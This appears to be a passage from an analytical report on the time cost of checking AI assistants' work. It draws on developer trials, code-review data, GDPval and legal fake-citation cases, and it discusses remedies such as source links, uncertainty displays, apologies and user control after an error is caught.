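Lijo reanalyzed the same 246 tasks and found that 19% is only one of several defensible answers. AI increased the time spent on a typical task by 19%, but it increased total hours by 24%. Both figures adjust for the programmers' forecasts, because the tasks that happened to allow AI were longer on average. Without this adjustment, the increase in total hours is 34%. The results are also uncertain because there were only 16 programmers, and Lijo's interval for the 19% figure runs from just below zero to 42%.

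These averages don't show how often AI helped. The programmers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Suppose two tasks took 10 and 30 minutes with AI, and two similar ones took 20 and 40 minutes without it. AI may have saved ten minutes on both tasks, or it may have cut a 40-minute task to 10 minutes and stretched a 20-minute task to 30. Lijo used this kind of reasoning to find that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

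Lijo also measured how long programmers spent fixing their finished code after another developer had reviewed it. They spent an average of 14.9 minutes if they had been free to use AI, and 9.7 minutes if they had not. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, programmers missed more problems in their own checks when they used AI, and left some of the work of finding them to the reviewers.

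### When programmers refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the others. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the others.

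METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty hours by hand. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

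Self-reports are much more favorable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. On average, they estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026 and 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. The survey doesn't contradict the trial, because value is not the same as speed, but METR has some doubts about the size of the estimates.

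### Twice the code, half the comments

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per developer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

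The firm reached its goal after ten months. The average rose from 21 pull requests a month to 44. More people were also writing code, so the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed grew from 19% to 84%.

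The next table shows roughly what these percentages mean for every 100 pull requests the firm had before.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers therefore did more work, but most of the increase was in approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely. But the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

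At this firm, checking did not use up the time that AI saved, because people checked a smaller share of the work. Any damage from this did not show up in the available records. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out problems that take longer to appear, such as code that is hard to maintain.

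When a human reviewed AI-written code, it took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval than other code by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This is calendar time, which includes waiting, so reviewers did not necessarily put in 20% more effort. AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments but needed no more rounds of revision.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the typical gap in review rates between these and AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it.

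### Checking the AI that checks

Having another AI do the review saves human time only if people don't then have to check that AI's work. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on a pull request were valid. Interviews for the same study suggest that teams may turn to AI review because they have too much code to review, but the survey did not show that AI review solved this problem.

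AI review can also be pure overhead. Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5 draft the three-company brief and Claude Sonnet 5.5 review it, and compared this with having Sonnet write the brief alone. The reviewer looked up every figure in all 20 of Haiku's drafts and found nothing to correct, because there were no errors. Drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much as using Sonnet alone and took 3.2 times as long. Neither method let an error through. A firm might not mind the extra time, since it was only minutes of computer time, but a person who kept checking an assistant that had stopped making mistakes would also be spending time without improving the work.

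### From code to finished software

The firm in He and colleagues' study counted pull requests, which come well before a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also measured later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all the tools, including agents that work unsupervised, saved 180% more changes to their code. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that other people can install.

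Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which AI output and human effort are hard to substitute for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra AI output is useless without extra human effort in proportion. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong this limit is:

output = [½ × (AI output)^−3 + ½ × (human effort)^−3]^(−1/3)

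Suppose AI output and human effort both start at 1, and overall output is also 1. If AI output rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, overall output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%. If human effort also doubled alongside the 180% rise in AI output, overall output would rise by 127%. In these conditions, an hour that a reviewer spends on extra checking after an error is a large loss, because human effort is the scarcer input.

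The gap between 180% and 30% overstates what checking takes, because the human effort in this model also includes deciding what to build and when to release it. Demand may be another limit. The researchers found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps during the first three months after launch. The study was observational, so developers who adopted AI may have differed from their matches in other ways.

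### Why review capped the speedup at 3.6

For other professions, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test by OpenAI, gives the clearest figures. The researchers collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, such as lawyers, nurses and engineers, and asked other professionals to compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. For the 220 tasks they analyzed in most detail, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess an AI's version.

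GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, took about 4.5 minutes per task, which makes it 90 times as fast as an expert. But somebody has to find out whether its work is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that an expert reviews every draft and does the whole task by hand if the draft is worse than an expert's. Graders preferred GPT-5's work 39% of the time, so the average task takes

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

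This is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, each round takes 113.5 minutes and succeeds 39% of the time, so the average task takes 113.5 ÷ 0.39, or 291 minutes. That is 1.39 times as fast as working without AI. The older GPT-4o, whose drafts won only 12.5% of the time, made the experts slower in both cases.

Lijo points out that review limits the speedup however good the drafts are. If every draft were perfect, the expert would still spend 4.5 minutes waiting and 109 reviewing, so the work could be at most about 3.6 times as fast (404 ÷ 113.5). If the model also answered instantly, the limit would rise only to 3.7.

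OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models, so the next table shows how the result changes as experts accept more of the drafts. The other figures stay the same. The "saved before review" column is the time the expert would save if they knew which drafts were good without reviewing them.

| Drafts accepted | Saved before review (minutes) | Review (minutes) | Left (minutes) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
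| 39% (GPT-5) | 153 | 109 | 44 | 1.12 |
| 70% | 278 | 109 | 169 | 1.72 |
| 90% | 359 | 109 | 250 | 2.63 |
| 100% | 400 | 109 | 291 | 3.56 |

Review used up 71% of the time GPT-5 saved, and would use up 27% even if every draft were perfect. Suppose one caught error makes an expert spend 20% longer, or about 22 minutes more, reviewing each later draft. That would remove half of the remaining savings with GPT-5, but only 9% with an assistant whose drafts were accepted 90% of the time. The better the assistant, the more extra checking a user can do and still save time.

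Several of the assumptions make AI look worse than it probably is. An expert may accept a draft that is slightly worse than their own. Other experts most often judged GPT-5's losing drafts acceptable but weaker than the human's work. Many of the rest would need some repair rather than a fresh start. The comparison also leaves out the review that an expert's own work usually gets. If that review took 109 minutes too, the cap would be about 4.5 instead of 3.6.

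Other assumptions, by contrast, make the savings look larger. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error. Experts described about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis, and missing one of these could cancel the savings from many good drafts. The 109 minutes is also how long graders took, and someone responsible for the work might take longer.

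### Faster or more accurate

In other studies, people did not check enough to protect the quality of the work. Lijo recalculated the results of an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes and got it right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred tasks. That is about 47 minutes saved for each extra wrong answer, so using the AI was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to correct. Correcting advice that a client has already acted on would probably take much longer.

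In a trial with physicians, AI had the opposite effect. Those who could use GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5% higher on a test of their reasoning. If we measured only time, we would count the earlier result as a success for AI and this one as a failure.

### Where checking is compulsory

A lawyer who signs a court filing has less choice about how much to check than the consultants did. In American federal courts, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, and some judges also ask for a statement that a person has checked anything an AI wrote. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented and kept defending those cases when the court questioned them. Michael Wilner, the retired judge who nearly relied on invented citations,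 ordered the law firms involved to pay about $31,000.

A $31,000 penalty equals the price of 62 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour. If every fake citation led to that penalty and looking up a citation took two minutes, checking would be worthwhile even if only one citation in 1,860 were fake. One caught error should therefore make little difference to a careful lawyer, who should already be looking up every citation.

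The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argued in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that lawyers' duty to verify AI output often cancels the benefit of using it. The more work they give to AI, the more they have to check by hand, so the net value may be negligible.

One objection to Yuvaraj's argument is that checking a citation takes far less time than finding one. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to find and read five cases on a point of law. If an assistant suggests five, and the lawyer spends two minutes confirming that each one exists and ten reading the relevant passage, checking them all takes one hour and the lawyer saves an hour. The saving disappears if each case needs 22 minutes of reading. It also disappears if the lawyer has to repeat the search to find out whether the assistant missed a better case, which checking the five would not reveal. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore stronger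 for research that has to be complete than for a list of citations.

One error can also change the rules for a whole firm. After the faulty citation was found in the expert's declaration for Anthropic, the law firm told the court that it had added several more levels of review. Such a rule applies to every filing, including those with nothing wrong in them. If it added two hours to each of 500 filings a year, one caught error would lead to 1,000 hours of extra checking a year. A written rule also stays in force until somebody removes it, even if people grow less suspicious as correct work comes in.

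### When it pays a firm to skip the check

Outside the courts, firms can respond to the cost of checking by checking less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that competition will push them to do so. In its model, the cost of having an AI do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The range of tasks that AI can do cheaply therefore grows faster than the range that people can afford to check.

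Catalini and colleagues suggest that this explains why chatbots and image generators caught on first, since people can judge a short answer or a picture in seconds. They expect trouble with long tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm that leaves such work unchecked keeps the savings, while customers or the public bear part of the damage. Skipping the checks may make sense for each firm, but hidden errors build up. Using AI to check AI may not help much if both miss the same errors.

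This argument is theoretical, and the firm that He and colleagues studied fits only part of it. Human review fell behind as AI wrote more code, and AI review took its place. The firm also sells its software to other businesses, so its customers could bear some of the damage from serious faults. But the number of changes each developer reversed grew more slowly than their pull requests, so there is no clear sign that hidden errors were building up. Leaving work unchecked is also the right choice when errors are rare enough, as the break-even error rate shows. The argument is most convincing where someone other than the firm bears the damage from errors and nobody can easily tell how common they are.

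In such a firm, a caught error might have little effect on checking. The employee who finds it may want to slow down, but the firm still gains by sending the work out quickly. If the error reaches customers and embarrasses the firm, the firm also has a reason to check more.

### What checking teaches the checker

Time-saved figures may also leave out a benefit of checking. Trattner proposes that people keep their ability to judge evidence mainly by practicing it, and that checking an AI's work is a form of practice. Suppose an AI says there isn't enough evidence that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, because the only trial was in trained athletes. Someone who copies the verdict learns little, but asking whether the people in the trial were like the people in the claim gives practice in a rule that also works for other claims.

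In the model, each genuine check adds one unit of practice, even if the person gets it wrong, as long as a correct explanation follows. Reading the explanation without checking first adds a small fraction of a unit. If that fraction were a tenth, someone who checked 20 of 100 claims would get 20 + 80 × 0.1, or 28 units. If an error then made them check 40 of the next 100, they would get 46 units from those. This example ignores forgetting, which the model includes.

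This leads to what Trattner calls the accuracy paradox, in which people may learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one they know to be fallible. Catching an error would then still benefit users after they stopped using the assistant, but only if it made them check more. A lawyer who already has to check every citation would learn no more after catching a fake one.

Trattner's paper contains theory and simulations, and nobody has yet tested its main prediction on people. It does cite a related experiment in high-school mathematics, in which students who practiced with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than students who practiced without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. The experiment shows that relying on AI can hinder learning, but not that checking the AI's answers would have prevented this.

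Office work also rarely comes with the correct explanations that the theory assumes. An analyst can find out whether a figure is right by opening the filings, and may get better at reading them, but may never learn whether a check of an assistant's forecast was any good. For junior staff, the lost practice could matter more than the minutes saved. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to need experienced people to verify AI's work just as the routine tasks that used to train them disappear.

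## What lowers the cost after an error has been caught?

Developers and employers can try to reduce the burden of checking after a user catches an error by making checks quicker, pointing users to the outputs most likely to be wrong, restoring their trust, or giving them more control over the result. Researchers have tested all four, but mostly on people who had no particular reason to be suspicious, so there is much less evidence about what helps someone who has just caught an error.

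### Making a check quicker

An analyst who doubts a net income figure has to find the right filing, page and column. A link to the source removes most of that work. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested whether links also change which answers people accept. Its 308 participants each answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An assistant called Theta, which was right half the time, gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, and how long they spent on a question when Theta was wrong.

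| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Seconds spent when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 53 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 63 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 83 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 86 |

People often agreed with wrong answers throughout because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong by themselves. Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to accept both. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the links' protection against wrong answers, perhaps because a fluent paragraph makes an answer seem complete.

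The links added about 30 seconds to a question when Theta was wrong and 11 when it was right. Across all the questions, participants' accuracy was about eight percentage points higher with links than with nothing, so each additional right answer took a little over four extra minutes. That is a short time if a wrong answer would waste ten hours, as in the analyst's brief, but a long time for a pub quiz.

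Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link. When people clicked a link for a question, they spent about twice as long on it. They still accepted 63% of Theta's wrong answers, compared with 76% when people had links but didn't click them. A link makes the evidence quicker to find, but the user still has to read the source and notice that it contradicts the answer.

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the error was visible without a click. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. The researchers suggest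 that software could find and highlight such contradictions to make errors easier to notice.

This experiment did not test links specifically on people who had just caught an error. Links may help those people more, because they already have a reason to click.

### Pointing to the doubtful parts

An analyst who does extra checking spends most of that time on drafts that are right. A display that showed which parts were doubtful could reduce this waste. The 192 participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* answered eight hard medical questions with the help of a language model that was wrong about half of them. One group saw only the model's answer. A second also saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third also saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw each word shaded red according to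 the model's uncertainty when it produced that word.

People with the diagram searched the web for 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, as they should with a good display. Overall, they searched for 25% of answers, compared with 34% among people who saw no scores, so most of the searches they skipped were probably for right answers. Both groups accepted about 52% of wrong answers, so searching less did not noticeably let more errors through.

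The researchers treat the drop in searching as a risk, because people may have relied on the model's scores instead of independent evidence. The questions were so hard that searching may not have helped much, so skipping it could do more harm on easier questions. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took, so the diagram did not save a measurable amount of time.

More detailed information about uncertainty does not necessarily lead to better checking. Red shading had no significant effect on searching. It raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73% but did not make people's answers more accurate, and some participants called it "visual noise". The single score made people less confident in their own answers without significantly changing how often they agreed with the model or searched.

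Such displays also depend on the quality of their scores. The researchers used the model's own estimates without correcting for overconfidence, and some participants noticed that high certainty did not always go with a good answer. This could matter a lot after a caught error, because an analyst who finds a wrong figure in a part marked as safe has reason to doubt the markings too. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people bet less after several confidently wrong answers, and the effect lasted. Participants in the medical experiment had no such experience of the display when they started.

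### Describing where the assistant fails

A developer can also tell users which kinds of task an assistant does badly, so they don't have to learn this from their own losses, as the people who played the assembly-line game with Marvin did. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people, who spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some had help from a simulated AI, and some had that help plus a note when an item was of a kind the AI often got wrong. Users might read, for example, that the AI was 20% accurate for this type of review.

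On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the notes were more accurate than people working alone. They were not more accurate on the satellite images, which people already labeled correctly about 90% of the time. They were not significantly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks than people who had the AI without notes.

The notes clearly helped people correct the AI's errors in only one case, telling red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones. People could do this by themselves, but the AI's wrong answers misled them unless a note warned them. Otherwise, the notes seem to have helped mainly by leading people to rely more on the AI for items without a note, where it was right 95% of the time. These results don't fully support Blanchard and colleagues' claim that the notes improved error detection in all three areas.

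Even a precise warning can be hard to use. Each review in the study was either genuine or fake, so anyone who knew that the AI was right about only 20% of a certain type could have reversed its answer and been right 80% of the time. Participants with the notes did no better on these reviews than those without. Cabrera and colleagues think that people did not know whether to overrule the AI, even when they knew it was probably wrong. An analyst with the filings could make better use of a note that the assistant often confuses quarters for companies whose year ends in June, because the analyst would know exactly what to look up.

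These participants learned about the AI's weaknesses before or as they encountered them. The study did not test whether a note about those weaknesses helps more, or less, once someone has caught an error. Such a note might keep the user from growing suspicious of other answers by giving the error a known and limited cause. But an error outside the listed weaknesses could make the user doubt the list.

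### Warning that mistakes are possible

The easiest remedy is a line under every answer saying that the assistant can make mistakes. This warning made no difference in the trial with medical students mentioned earlier, which Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu described in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026).

A notice that appears under every answer, right or wrong, doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check. Someone who has just caught an error also learns nothing new from it.

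A warning can still make people more cautious in general. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in pictures with advice from a language model. A permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the task. But they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad, and some people became more confident after a poor decision about whether to rely on the model. If a warning makes users equally wary of everything, they lose some of the benefit of right answers. Letting people experience failures during training has had more promising results, as in the spacecraft experiments.

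### Apologizing for the error

Chatbots apologize readily, but users want different apologies for different mistakes. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, caught a chatbot in an error. It had given the wrong time for a booking, made up a reference, or suggested nursing or teaching to Alice because she was a woman. Participants chose between two apologies at a time. Some apologies said only "I'm sorry", some explained the cause of the mistake, and some expressed sympathy for its effects. Every apology came with a correction that satisfied Alice.

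People generally preferred the explanations, but they tended to favor sympathy after the biased suggestion and had no clear preference after the made-up reference. They were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong booking time than after the other two mistakes. This makes sense because confusion about time zones is a narrow fault, while a chatbot that invents one reference may well invent others.

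An explanation can be more useful than sympathy because it may help the user decide what else to check. If the chatbot ignored a time zone, Alice should check other times it has given her, but she has little reason to doubt an address. In the earlier example with three parts of a brief, knowing the cause of an error for certain was worth almost three hours of the analyst's time. But the researchers wrote these explanations themselves, and a real chatbot's explanation of its own mistake may be wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* cites research showing that such explanations often do not match how the model reached its answer. An analyst who narrows the search because of a false explanation could miss important errors.

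The participants judged conversations they were not part of and had no later answers to check, so their choices show which apologies people like but not how an apology affects checking. Participants in Quinn's (2018) master's thesis, *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, experienced the failures themselves. The 74 students played taxi drivers choosing customers with the help of an automated aid that failed in a fifth of the trials. After each failure, the aid displayed a message that either apologized or denied responsibility. The messages presented the failures as a lack of competence in one half of the session and a lack of integrity in the other.

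Quinn expected the results to match a 2004 experiment by Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks, in which people watched job candidates respond to accusations of filing an incorrect tax return. Apologies had worked better when the accusation suggested incompetence, and denials when it suggested dishonesty. People likewise trusted the taxi aid more when it apologized for incompetence than for a lack of integrity. After denials, the kind of failure made no significant difference.

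Every student received an apology or a denial, so the experiment cannot show whether either was better than saying nothing. Each student also saw 80 failures, far more than the single error that concerns the analyst. Neither the students' ratings of how much they relied on the aid nor the time they took differed significantly.

The timing of an apology may also matter. Quinn cites an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) in which a simulated robot guided people. The robot's apologies and promises affected whether people followed it only if it made them just before the next decision, not straight after the failure. If the same is true of chatbots, an apology right after an error may do little for a user who doesn't need the assistant again until the following week.

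Correcting an error in front of the user may not repair trust either. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a semester's courses with a human adviser, who sometimes failed to notice that a course was not allowed. In some versions an AI caught the mistake, either because the adviser asked it to check or because it was monitoring the conversation. Every final schedule was valid, but people still had less trust in an adviser who had made a mistake and were less willing to use that adviser again. Seeing the AI correct the mistake did not significantly reduce this loss of trust or raise trust in the AI.

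The mistake here was a human's, so the result applies to assistants only by analogy. It suggests that if a second AI visibly corrects an assistant's draft, the user may still hold the error against the assistant and give the second AI little credit, and so keep checking work that the second AI has already made safe.

### What restored trust can cost

Even an apology that restores trust can leave the user worse off. Suppose a caught error raises analyst A's estimate of the assistant's error rate from 1% to 2%, so A spends 3.5 more minutes checking each brief. If an apology then brings the estimate back to 1%, A saves those 3.5 minutes, but the assistant makes as many mistakes as it did before the apology.

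If 2% of the assistant's drafts are wrong, the earlier figures show that the extra checking was worthwhile. When an apology ends that checking, errors go uncaught in 1.7% of briefs instead of 0.85%, and the apology wastes 1.5 minutes per brief overall. If only 1% of drafts are wrong, the apology saves a minute. Restoring trust therefore helps only users who had become too suspicious, but an apology restores trust equally well in users who had not. A's timesheet would show the same saving in both cases.

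None of these studies of apologies and corrections measured whether people with restored trust let more errors through. An apology would be safer if it came with evidence about the error rate, such as a test showing that the developer had fixed the cause. The user would then have a good reason to check less.

### Letting people change the result

Some users stop using the assistant after an error, and quicker checks and better displays can't help them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had shown that people often reject a forecasting model after seeing its errors. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they tested whether letting people adjust the model's forecasts would help.

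In the first study, 288 people predicted how high school students had scored on a mathematics test. They knew that a statistical model missed a student's percentile by 17.5 points on average. When they had to either accept its forecasts unchanged or use only their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it. A later study found that the size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. Of the people who could not change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 68% of those who could move them by two percentiles and 71% of those who could move them by five or ten.

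People in these studies chose before they had seen the model make errors. The fourth study, with 818 people, tested what happened afterwards. Participants first made ten forecasts, and then learned how far off they had been on average. Some had to use the model's figures unchanged, while others could adjust them. Only those who could not adjust the figures became significantly less satisfied with the method and less confident in it. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the figures chose to use the model alone, compared with 12% of the others. This is some of the best evidence that a remedy keeps more people using a model after they learn of its errors, although participants learned about ten forecasts at once rather than catching a single mistake.

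Participants could adjust the model's forecasts but not check them, because they had no source in which to look up the right answer. In the second round, people who could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles missed by 17.9 points on average, about the same as people who used the model alone (18.2). Those who could change the forecasts as much as they liked missed by 20.3, and those who used only their own forecasts missed by 24.5. Control helped because it kept people using the model, but too much control reduced that benefit.

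Analysts can already edit an assistant's draft, which may be one reason to expect them to reject chatbots outright less often than forecasting models. But rewriting a few sentences could make an analyst feel better about a draft without exposing a wrong figure in it. Edits are more useful if they follow from a check.

### Faster checks or fewer errors after a caught error

Halving the time it takes to find an error and halving the error rate help different users. The earlier comparison assumed an analyst who knew the error rate and checked for the best length of time, but someone who has just caught an error may do neither. Suppose again that A, who caught the error, spends eighteen minutes fully checking each of the next fifty drafts, while B, who missed it, checks none. The table gives the total minutes each loses to checking, repairs and escaped errors.

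| | A, one draft in ten wrong | B, one draft in ten wrong | A, one draft in fifty wrong | B, one draft in fifty wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,245 | 3,000 | 969 | 600 |
| Checks take half as long | 795 | 3,000 | 519 | 600 |
| Half as many errors | 1,073 | 1,500 | 935 | 300 |

Faster checks save A 450 minutes whatever the error rate. Halving the errors saves A 173 minutes if one draft in ten was wrong to begin with, and 35 minutes if one in fifty was. Halving the errors would save A more than faster checks only if over 26% of drafts were wrong to begin with. Faster checks don't help B unless B starts using them, but a better assistant helps B a great deal.

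When one draft in fifty is wrong, A, who reacts to the caught error, loses 369 minutes compared with B, who doesn't. With faster checks, A saves 81 minutes instead. With half as many errors, A loses 635 minutes, because A keeps checking even though the drafts are less likely to be wrong.

For an analyst who knew the error rate and chose the better of a full check and no check, faster checks would save more than halving the errors if between 3.9% and 26% of drafts were wrong. Outside that range, halving the errors would save more.

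When a user adjusts the length of each check, faster checking reduces the extra time spent soon after a caught error but makes the extra checking last longer. If A starts from the Beta(1, 99) belief and every later brief is correct, halving the average time needed to find an error from five minutes to two and a half reduces A's extra checking over fifty briefs from 153 minutes to 87. But quicker checks are also worth making when errors are rarer, so A would keep checking more than B for 371 correct briefs instead of 135, and the total extra checking would rise from 242 minutes to about 416.

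Halving the error rate doesn't change A's extra checking if A doesn't know about it. If both analysts had good evidence of the improvement and halved their estimates of the error rate, B would stop checking and A would check the next brief for 0.8 minutes. That is less than half the 1.7 minutes of extra checking that remain when checks are twice as fast. A developer can therefore reduce extra checking after a caught error more by halving the error rate than by halving the time a check takes, but only if users have reason to believe the error rate has fallen.
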